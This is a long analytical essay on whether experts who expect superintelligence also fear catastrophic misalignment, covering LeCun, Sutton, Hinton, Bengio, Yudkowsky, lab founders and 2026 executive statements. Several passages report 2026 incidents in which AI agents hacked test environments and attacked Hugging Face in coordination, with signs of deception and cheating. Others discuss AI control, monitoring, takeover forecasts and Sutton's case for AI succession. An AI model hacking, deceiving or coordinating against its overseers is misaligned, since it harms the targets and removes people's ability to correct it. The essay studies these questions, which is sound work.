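Yann LeCun is probably the best-known scientist who expects superhuman AI and doesn't fear it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. According to Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually, through systems that are each a little smarter than the last. Developers would build machines as smart as a cat first, and could add safeguards as they went. Many groups would be building AI at the same time, so people could use well-behaved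 systems against any that went wrong. He also argued that nobody has much reason to give a machine the urge to dominate.

LeCun compared AI to the turbojet. Engineers didn't begin with a general theory of jet safety, but made engines safer as they improved their designs over decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, told Fridman that existential risks allow no second chance. This is a good objection to the comparison, because engineers can learn from an engine that fails. LeCun could reply that the early failures of AI will be small, but his argument then depends heavily on his forecast of gradual progress. Koçak and colleagues trace four of the seven disagreements between the two men to that forecast.

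LeCun's recent statements are mostly about what present AI can't do. In December 2025 he said that trying to reach superintelligence just by training large language models was complete nonsense and would never work, according to Agenda Digitale's *AMI Labs*. He told a Paris audience in September 2026 that such models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) quotes his hope that this approach will lead to better planning and reasoning and "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year.

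LeCun has different reasons for not fearing current language models and the systems he expects to replace them. He thinks language models are too limited to be dangerous, and that their replacements won't be dangerous because developers will give them explicit objectives and safeguards, such as a rule to obey humans. In 2024 he said that language models can't be controlled in this way. If he is wrong about their limits, and they do lead to superintelligence, his argument about design won't apply to them. His lack of fear about the AI that most companies are now building therefore depends on his low opinion of its capability, even though he accepts superintelligence in general. This makes him a less clear example of holding one belief without the other than he first appears.

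Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun isn't "at all" worried about AI wiping out humanity. He blames the hacking incidents of 2026 on leaky, badly designed test environments and says that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." This is an odd defence of AI, because an AI that does exactly what people ask is what Stuart Russell warns about. LeCun's claim that better containment would have prevented the incidents is more convincing, but it is little evidence about a system clever enough to defeat good containment.

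He sees a serious danger in people taking control of AI. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will come to control what information people see.

### Richard Sutton

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award with Andrew Barto for developing reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. Like LeCun, he thinks the industry relies too much on language models. In a podcast described in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says these models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he expects the rest to follow. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he gave a talk on growing superintelligence from experience at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, and said that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years. In an earlier interview,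 IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% within five years and 50% within fifteen.

Sutton doesn't think people will or should keep such machines under control. He told IBM that we should think of AI as we think of children, whom we guide and teach until they become independent. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity instead of resisting it. Most people who fear losing control to AI would consider that outcome a disaster.

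This is a difference of values, which the usual terms don't describe well. A permanent handover to AI would count as an existential catastrophe even if it was friendly. But it would not be a catastrophe of misalignment if the machine's makers meant it to become independent, because the machine would not be pursuing unintended goals. If Sutton took a survey question about the chance of human disempowerment literally, his answer might make him look like one of the most worried people in the sample.

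Some of Fridman's guests divided in the same way. Four argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out, which they saw as good news. Six warned that AI would make humans obsolete and take over as the dominant species. These futures overlap a good deal, so it might be hard to tell the optimists from the pessimists by their predictions alone.

Sutton also makes a causal claim that evidence could in principle settle. He thinks that AI brought up with trust will learn to coexist with people, and that treating it as an enemy risks producing systems with strong reasons to resist. The comparison with children is the weak point of this argument, because a child inherits a human brain that is ready to pick up human attitudes, and nobody has shown that kindness would have the same effect on a machine.

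### Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that both utopians and doomsayers treat AI as something like a separate species. They instead compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarize one with the line "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts."

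This is compatible with very impressive AI. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. He calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and is glad that people study them. But he thinks a more capable model's effects on the world will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks in between. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an astonishing new model shouldn't lead anyone to abandon that view.

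Their case against catastrophe is largely about what people and organisations can do. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, distinguish alignment (getting a system's goals right) from control (limiting the damage it can do if its goals are wrong). They think extra money and effort would achieve more on control, and that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

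Of the four premises in the argument for catastrophe, LeCun disputes those about drives and training, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the last one, that people can't correct a far more capable agent. Their answer is more robust than LeCun's in one respect, since it doesn't depend on anyone succeeding in giving AI good goals, but it does require companies to take precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident about this in 2025 and that control of AI agents is not a solved problem. Control methods will keep working only if they improve as fast as the agents do, and Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that this will happen.

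This optimism depends on how capable AI is after all. Isolation and monitoring are plausible defences against agents that are incompetent at hiding their traces, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe those of 2026. People use the word "superintelligence" to raise the question of whether the same defences would hold against a machine far beyond human ability. Rejecting the concept leaves that question unanswered and makes it harder to ask.

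### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus agrees with LeCun that language models are not enough for general intelligence. But while LeCun thinks a system with a poor grasp of the world is too weak to threaten humanity, Marcus thinks that poor grasp makes the system dangerous once people connect it to everything. In March 2023, Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

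LeCun and Marcus show that people who doubt current methods can still disagree about the risk. But they are partly talking about different disasters. LeCun is usually denying that AI will take over the world, and Marcus, though alarmed, doesn't expect today's models to do that either. An unreliable system with too much access could cause a terrible accident or help a criminal kill a great many people, but it is much harder to see how it would permanently disempower humanity. So Marcus is better evidence that people who doubt current AI can worry about misalignment than that they can have a high p(doom).

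### Two changes of mind in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio once thought that AI smarter than people was far off. In 2023 both decided it could come much sooner and began to warn of catastrophe. They are the most famous examples of people adopting the two beliefs together.

Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He said he had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He changed his mind partly because thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it, whereas people can pass on what they know only slowly, by talking and writing. He had concluded that machines might have a better way of learning than brains do. At the time, he feared that such systems would try to gain more and more control, according to iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα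 να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's views. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes a talk in which he said he had expected AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might be only a few years away. According to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, he has described himself as desperate at that time, because he had begun to take seriously the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems and had no idea how to solve the problem.

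A change in when they expected superintelligence can explain much of this, without any change in how dangerous they thought it would be. Bengio's account suggests that ChatGPT also gave him a reason to think hard about the main arguments about AI with bad goals. Those arguments had been in print for years, and ChatGPT didn't add much to them. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier and that he had concentrated on the good side of his work.

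Belief in superintelligence can plausibly lead to belief in catastrophic misalignment in a way that surveys tend to miss. Expecting powerful AI soon makes the question of its goals feel urgent, and some people who study that question become more worried. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is built then rises along with their confidence that AI will become that capable. This is partly sound inference and partly an effect of paying more attention to the problem. Hinton and Bengio are also evidence against the idea that only selection links the beliefs, because both had spent decades making AI more capable before they became known for fearing it.

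LeCun's example makes it hard to generalise from Hinton and Bengio. He worked under Hinton in Toronto as a young researcher, helped to build the same field and saw the same chatbot, but he didn't change his mind about AI's dangers or accept that language models had brought human-level AI close. The three prizewinners fit the correlation between the beliefs rather well if belief in superintelligence means expecting AI to arrive soon by present methods. They fit it less well if it means only expecting superintelligence to exist someday, because all three expect that and only two are afraid.

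### What Hinton and Bengio think now

In December 2024 Hinton put the risk of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. He sounds more worried now, since his earlier estimate comes to between 3% and 7% per decade if spread evenly over the 30 years, but he may always have expected most of the danger to come early. He has said that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

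Hinton proposes avoiding the danger by making AI care about people. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that he wants AI to care for people as a mother cares for her child, and that he says humanity is "toast" without such care. In Sutton's comparison, AI is the child. Hinton told the Guardian in 2026 that he isn't a "doomer", since AI could also bring a wonderful future, but he added that humanity might have been better off if nobody had developed it.

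Hinton's fears also depend on whom he trusts. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that on 11 November 2026 he passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, that an AI takeover could happen within 18 months. Hinton called this terrifying and planned to repeat it to a group of government leaders. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15%, and in November he said it would be something like a coin toss if AI companies built as fast as they could. Hinton is a leading expert on neural networks, but he was relaying a forecast by a specialist in AI safety, much as the forecasters in the 2023 study said they would follow respected experts on their own side.

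HotNews.ro reports that Bengio told Fortune in early 2026 that his confidence in humanity's future had risen by a big margin because of his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. He aims to build a "Scientist AI" designed only to understand the world and give honest, probabilistic answers. It would have no goals of its own and no reason to please or persuade anybody. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) adds that he wants to use such a system to supervise more powerful ones.

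Bengio was no less convinced that superintelligence was coming, but he now thought people could build it safely. Unlike in 2023, one belief changed without the other. AI companies, however, kept building agents that pursue goals. In February he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and mentioned early signs of deception and cheating. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* treated the summer's hacking incidents as part of a longer history of misalignment. A few days later he said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026).

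A person can consistently think that a safe design exists and be frightened because hardly anyone is using it. But Bengio's p(doom) therefore depends on a forecast about companies and governments as well as on his views about machines. He told CBS News in November that the danger grows as AI becomes more intelligent, whether the AI or its users have the bad goals. He wants developers to stop making ever more capable systems.

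### Did 2026 move the sceptics?

LeCun has conceded a little about capability and apparently nothing about risk. In Seoul in October, he said that AI merely replays knowledge people have already accumulated, with two large exceptions, mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still called AI taking over the world science fiction, and said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That safeguard is much weaker than the built-in obedience he has in mind for future systems, and it might not stop an agent from hacking a company to pass a test.

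Kapoor and Narayanan changed their views more, on both subjects. They say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, partly because they had paid too little attention to how uneven its abilities are. They also admit they neglected the dangers of AI that companies are still developing and testing, as opposed to AI in widespread use. They now consider cyberattacks by autonomous agents an urgent risk, but they reject the view that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They take the incidents as support for their belief that danger will grow gradually, since the agents' misbehaviour became public and drew a fierce reaction while the agents were still far from causing serious harm.

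Others could read the same events as a warning that came just in time. Hinton compares the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and expects something more like Chernobyl soon. He agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that small failures will come before large ones, but disagrees with them about whether people will learn enough from the small ones. That question is about institutions, and no advance in AI capability can settle it.

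In July 2026, Sutton gave much the same dates as in his earlier interview, and his argument for succession never depended on them. Marcus still expects superintelligence eventually and still distrusts the methods companies are using to pursue it.

Better AI changed few of these men's minds about catastrophe, which is unsurprising because none of them had based his view of the danger on AI being bad at mathematics or programming. It should have had the most effect on people who were calm only because they thought superintelligence was far off, like some of the ten guests who made that argument to Fridman. Koçak and colleagues' interviews end in March 2026, before the hacking incidents and the Riemann proof, so they can't show whether any of the ten changed their minds.

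## How the two beliefs came to spread together

The arguments about machines with bad goals that Bengio took up after ChatGPT were decades old, and the first people to write about superintelligence were already uneasy about it. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as adding that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. In another talk that year, Turing said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

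I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, turned the idea into an argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) began by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

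Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out both that proviso and his opening sentence. Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy only after Good's death.

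Good seems to have believed in superintelligence for more than thirty years while his view of the outcome reversed. He gave rivalry between countries as the reason, which puts him closer to Critch, who writes about runaway companies, than to Bostrom.

### Enthusiasts who weren't afraid

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good, forecast superhuman intelligence, and asked whether humanity would survive it. He called the arrival of such intelligence the "singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Some who adopted the word were much more cheerful about the prospect. Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity around 2045, was broadly optimistic, and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky was impatient for it to arrive.

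In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky announced a web page that gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later explained in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that he had assumed a superintelligence would be supremely moral, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and because nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee.

In 1997 he tried to prove that building one was the right thing to do. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another of his later essays, reconstructs the argument:

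1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good, so this possibility gives no reason to do one thing rather than another, and we can ignore it.
3. If it does, people have failed to find the meaning, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them.
4. Anyone who objects that the machine would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right, or that nothing is right or wrong.

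The argument leaves out the case in which something does matter but the machine doesn't care about it. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what was right would have to do it. Häggström calls this claim moral internalism.

In December 1998 Bostrom wrote to Yudkowsky on an email list that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a superintelligence might recognise what was good without being motivated to do it. He wanted developers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer." He argued that people would get the values wrong, that a careless definition of "human" could condemn everyone to endless misery, and that the AI should instead look for correct answers. He thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

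He expected a machine that would do the right thing, whether or not that was good for people, so calling it benevolent is a little too simple. He also already believed that people can't reliably give a machine the goals they intend, which is one of the main premises of the modern argument for catastrophe. His belief in moral convergence made the future look safe to him, and once he abandoned it, the other beliefs he already held gave him reason to expect disaster.

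### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed greater intelligence brought greater morality. But according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated its purpose on early tax forms as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design a benevolent machine.

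These accounts are compatible if Yudkowsky is right about his own state of mind. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that Friendly AI began as a contingency plan in case life had no meaning. He still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then a 20% chance, but each time he repaired his argument for going fast. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls realising in late 2002 that carrying out his 1997 proposals would have been fatal. He decided to stop and say that he didn't yet know how to build such an AI safely. Bourgon dates the institute's own shift to alignment to around 2003.

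Memoirs are weak evidence, especially when the author's institute has come to depend on the conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote these essays in 2008, and says he finds it too painful to read his old work. But the 1998 emails broadly support his account. They also show that he heard the main objection to his view four years before it persuaded him. That delay is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from an experiment with a five-minute reading.

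By 2003 he was about as confident in superintelligence as before, but he had completely changed his estimate of the danger. The community that now holds both beliefs can't have persuaded him of the danger, because he and his colleagues had not yet built most of that community.

### How the ideas became a package

They built it partly to recruit people. In April 2003, according to the timeline, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality to attract talent. He went on to write hundreds of essays about probability, bias and clear thinking, known as the Sequences, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the community site he started in 2009. The Sequences include the essays about his change of mind, so a reader who came to learn about probability could pick up both the belief in superintelligence and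 the fear of it from the same author.

Bourgon says the institute mainly aimed to establish such communities and fields from about 2006 to 2012. It had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel soon agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations. From 2006 to 2012 it held annual Singularity Summits, which Kurzweil helped to start, so optimists and worriers spoke at the same events.

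In an early summary of its views, the Singularity Institute said it did not see its job as predicting whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, though it already described the danger as indifference rather than malice. By 2024, the institute, now called MIRI, expected human extinction.

Bostrom brought the same combination of ideas to universities and then to a wider public. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he was quite hopeful that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, but stressed how much would depend on its designers. His 2014 book focused on the danger and reached people with the money to start companies.

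Philanthropists also helped people make careers of working on these ideas. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. It employed Carlsmith, paid for the 2023 forecasting study and supported AI Impacts. A good deal of the evidence on whether the two beliefs go together comes from people in this one fairly small network, though that doesn't make their results wrong.

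By the autumn of 2023, that network seemed to expect advanced AI much sooner than the rest of the field did. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median respondent expected AGI in nine years. At about the same time, the combined forecast in the AI Impacts survey was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years. The definitions differ, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

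None of this shows how many readers the essays persuaded, because readers who weren't persuaded left no record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that newcomers tended to know about Yudkowsky's contributions but not the worse parts of his forecasting record. If so, some of them trusted him more than they should have. However, Robin Hanson, the other main writer on Overcoming Bias during those years, must have had as much exposure to the argument as almost anyone, and he still rejects Yudkowsky's conclusions.

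### Into the laboratories

Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics about ideal agents that can learn to do well in a very wide range of settings. But he ended by arguing that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster.

That September, Legg commented on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Yudkowsky wanted to solve the safety problem before anyone built a powerful AI, and Legg thought this was risky. He wrote that somebody working without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also argued that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful one, so the careful group was unlikely to be first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building it faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

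Legg's objection helps explain why someone who fears superintelligence might try to build it. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He and Hassabis spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, and Thiel became an early investor. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and said the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%.

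OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book, as Elon Musk had. That May, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December.

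The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence of motive than a press release, because Altman didn't write it for the public. But he was writing to Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, so he had good reason to sound as though he agreed.

The founders' letters also show that they feared dictatorship as well as misalignment. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, told Musk that the company's proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They reminded him that OpenAI was meant to prevent an AGI dictatorship, including one under Hassabis. A person can fear this even if they assume AGI will do exactly what its owner says.

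Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic the following year. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper on AI systems that do things their designers didn't intend. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to take people you trust and pursue your own. The lead investor in Anthropic's first funding round was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also given money to MIRI and invested in DeepMind.

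If the people who left OpenAI were more worried than those who stayed, their departure made its remaining staff less worried on average without changing anyone's mind. It also meant that Anthropic started with staff who were unusually likely to hold both beliefs.

### How recruitment can create a correlation

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers. The capability belief is held by 30% and the risk belief by 20%, and the two are unrelated:

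- 600 people hold both beliefs.
- 2,400 hold only the capability belief.
- 1,400 hold only the risk belief.
- 5,600 hold neither.

Suppose that 2% of the people with exactly one of the beliefs take a job at a company building AGI or a group working on AI safety, and so do 0.5% of those with neither. That makes 48 recruits with only the capability belief, 28 with only the risk belief, and 28 with neither. Whether the beliefs look connected among the recruits depends on how many of the 600 people with both beliefs also take such jobs.

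| Share of people with both beliefs who join | Recruits with both | Risk belief among recruits who expect superintelligence | Risk belief among recruits who don't |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 12 | 20% | 50% |
| 8% | 48 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 120 | 71% | 50% |

Either belief alone makes a person four times as likely to join. If the effects multiply, someone with both is 16 times as likely, which gives the 8% in the middle row. Both beliefs are then much more common among recruits than in the field, but a recruit who holds one is no more or less likely than other recruits to hold the other. The beliefs become positively linked among recruits only if holding both makes a person more than 16 times as likely to join.

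Holding both beliefs may well have a bigger effect on what people do than holding either one alone. Someone who expects superintelligence but isn't afraid of it can work on any profitable use of AI, and someone who fears misalignment but thinks powerful AI is a century away can leave the problem for later. A person who thinks superintelligence is coming soon and might kill everyone has a reason to drop everything else.

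In the top row, holding both beliefs gives someone no more reason to join than holding one, and recruits who hold one belief are less likely to hold the other. So selection doesn't automatically make the two beliefs go together, which is the pattern people use it to explain.

Across the whole field, including the recruits, 20% of those who expect superintelligence believe in catastrophic misalignment, the same share as among those who don't expect it. Recruitment of this kind could therefore explain a correlation within MIRI or Anthropic, but not one across AI research as a whole. Hiring by a few organizations can't easily explain the link that O'Donovan and colleagues found in their much broader sample, though people who hold both beliefs may have been more willing to answer that survey.

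### The charge of a shared ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the hope for AGI and the fear of it come from the same ideology. TESCREAL stands for seven movements, including transhumanism (which wants to use technology to improve human beings), rationalism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and say the movements still share members, funders and a dream of replacing flawed humanity with something better. In their view, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both help make AGI seem inevitable and draw attention away from the harm that AI companies already do.

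They are right about the overlap. The same few people appear among the institute's donors, the summits' speakers and the companies' founders. But their explanation of the fear fits the history less well. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky was a transhumanist who believed in superintelligence but didn't fear it, and Kurzweil never came to fear it much. A shared ideology may explain why these people took superintelligence seriously decades before most computer scientists did, but something else must explain why only some of them became frightened.

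The origin of an idea can't settle whether it's true, either. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which is useful even to his critics. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't depend on the motives of the people who say it would be.

The origin of a belief does affect how much weight widespread agreement deserves. If a hundred people believe in a catastrophe because they read the same essays and trusted the author, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the essays. Agreement among people who reached the conclusion independently is stronger evidence. Good appears to have reached it independently in 1998, and so may the researchers in Gates's interviews who accepted the case for misalignment without having heard of AI alignment.

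## What AI executives and their staff say and do

Several founders of the leading AI companies wrote about AI catastrophe years before they had products to sell. Now they have investors and regulators to think about, and critics suspect them of ulterior motives whether they warn people about the danger or reassure them.

### Seven executives

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written the most on the subject. In January 2026 he wrote that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything" and that disaster was plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was more alarmed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave his views in his August manifesto and in an interview with Axios, which JawaPos' *Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. The other executives have often done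 no more than make a remark or sign a statement. Financial Express gives recent remarks by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Business Today quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

| Executive | On how capable AI will become | On the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Soon better than humans at "essentially everything" (January 2026) | More capable agents, as misaligned as today's, could do catastrophic damage (September 2026) |
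| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI (2015) | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (2015); companies need to pace themselves (September 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI is a few years away (July 2026) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (May 2023) |
| Elon Musk | AI could become the greatest source of abundance (2026) | Humans will lose control in about ten years (July 2026) |
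| Mark Zuckerberg | People will be using superintelligence in the next few years (August 2026) | Centralised control is more worrying than any specific risk that others discuss (August 2026) |
| Satya Nadella | Superintelligence is worth pursuing, on conditions (September 2026) | AI that people don't control is "not worth pursuing" (September 2026) |
| Jensen Huang | Signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" (September 2026) | Predictions of an AI apocalypse are "complete nonsense" (2026) |

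The first four accept both beliefs, though Hassabis is hard to place. He forecasts AGI rather than superintelligence, and the signatories of the 2023 statement did not specify what would cause the extinction. In July 2026, however, he predicted ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed and called for a US-led global watchdog, so he is concerned. Musk's forecast is stark, but people could lose control of AI without dying out.

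Huang sees "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030", but someone who fears a catastrophe in the 2040s could agree with him. Nadella states a condition without saying how likely companies are to meet it, so he might think the danger is large or tiny.

Only Zuckerberg clearly expects superintelligence and also plays down the danger from it. He wants a balance of power among AI systems. He also wants most computing power to go towards people's own goals, as Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*. Rival systems could contain a bad one if they were good themselves, but not if they all had the same fault, which is quite possible if companies train them in similar ways. Amodei writes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Those agents all came from one company, though, so their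 cooperation is only weak evidence that rival companies' systems would cooperate with each other.

Hardly anyone who runs a large AI company doubts that very powerful AI is coming, so executives' views can't show whether people who doubt superintelligence worry less about AI. But executives who expect superintelligence at around the same time, and who have seen similar models, can still disagree sharply about the danger.

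### From one sentence to a speed limit

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short enough that people could sign it whether they feared misuse or misalignment, and however likely they thought extinction was. Signing committed nobody to anything, and sceptics objected that some signatories were still funding AI research.

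*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies as of July 2026, warned that automated AI research might push AI's abilities beyond what people can understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing that process, but did not call for a slowdown to begin. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

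On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which disturbed him. He thought a swarm of agents with "greater *capabilities* but a similar level of *misalignment*" could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

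Amodei's second reason is that he expects equally misaligned agents to do more damage as they become more capable. That inference would fail if alignment improved as fast as capability, and he wants to slow AI development so that it can. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

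In an essay, Dario Amodei proposed that each AI company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that people still had to work out the details, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Altman agreed about pacing and was the only one of the three to make a commitment, promising to let in outside evaluators too.

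On 29 September six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work, and to put a board committee in charge of oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

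People with views as different as Amodei's and Huang's were willing to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signer believes. American officials who talk about superintelligence may also now mean only ordinary AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump ordered the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

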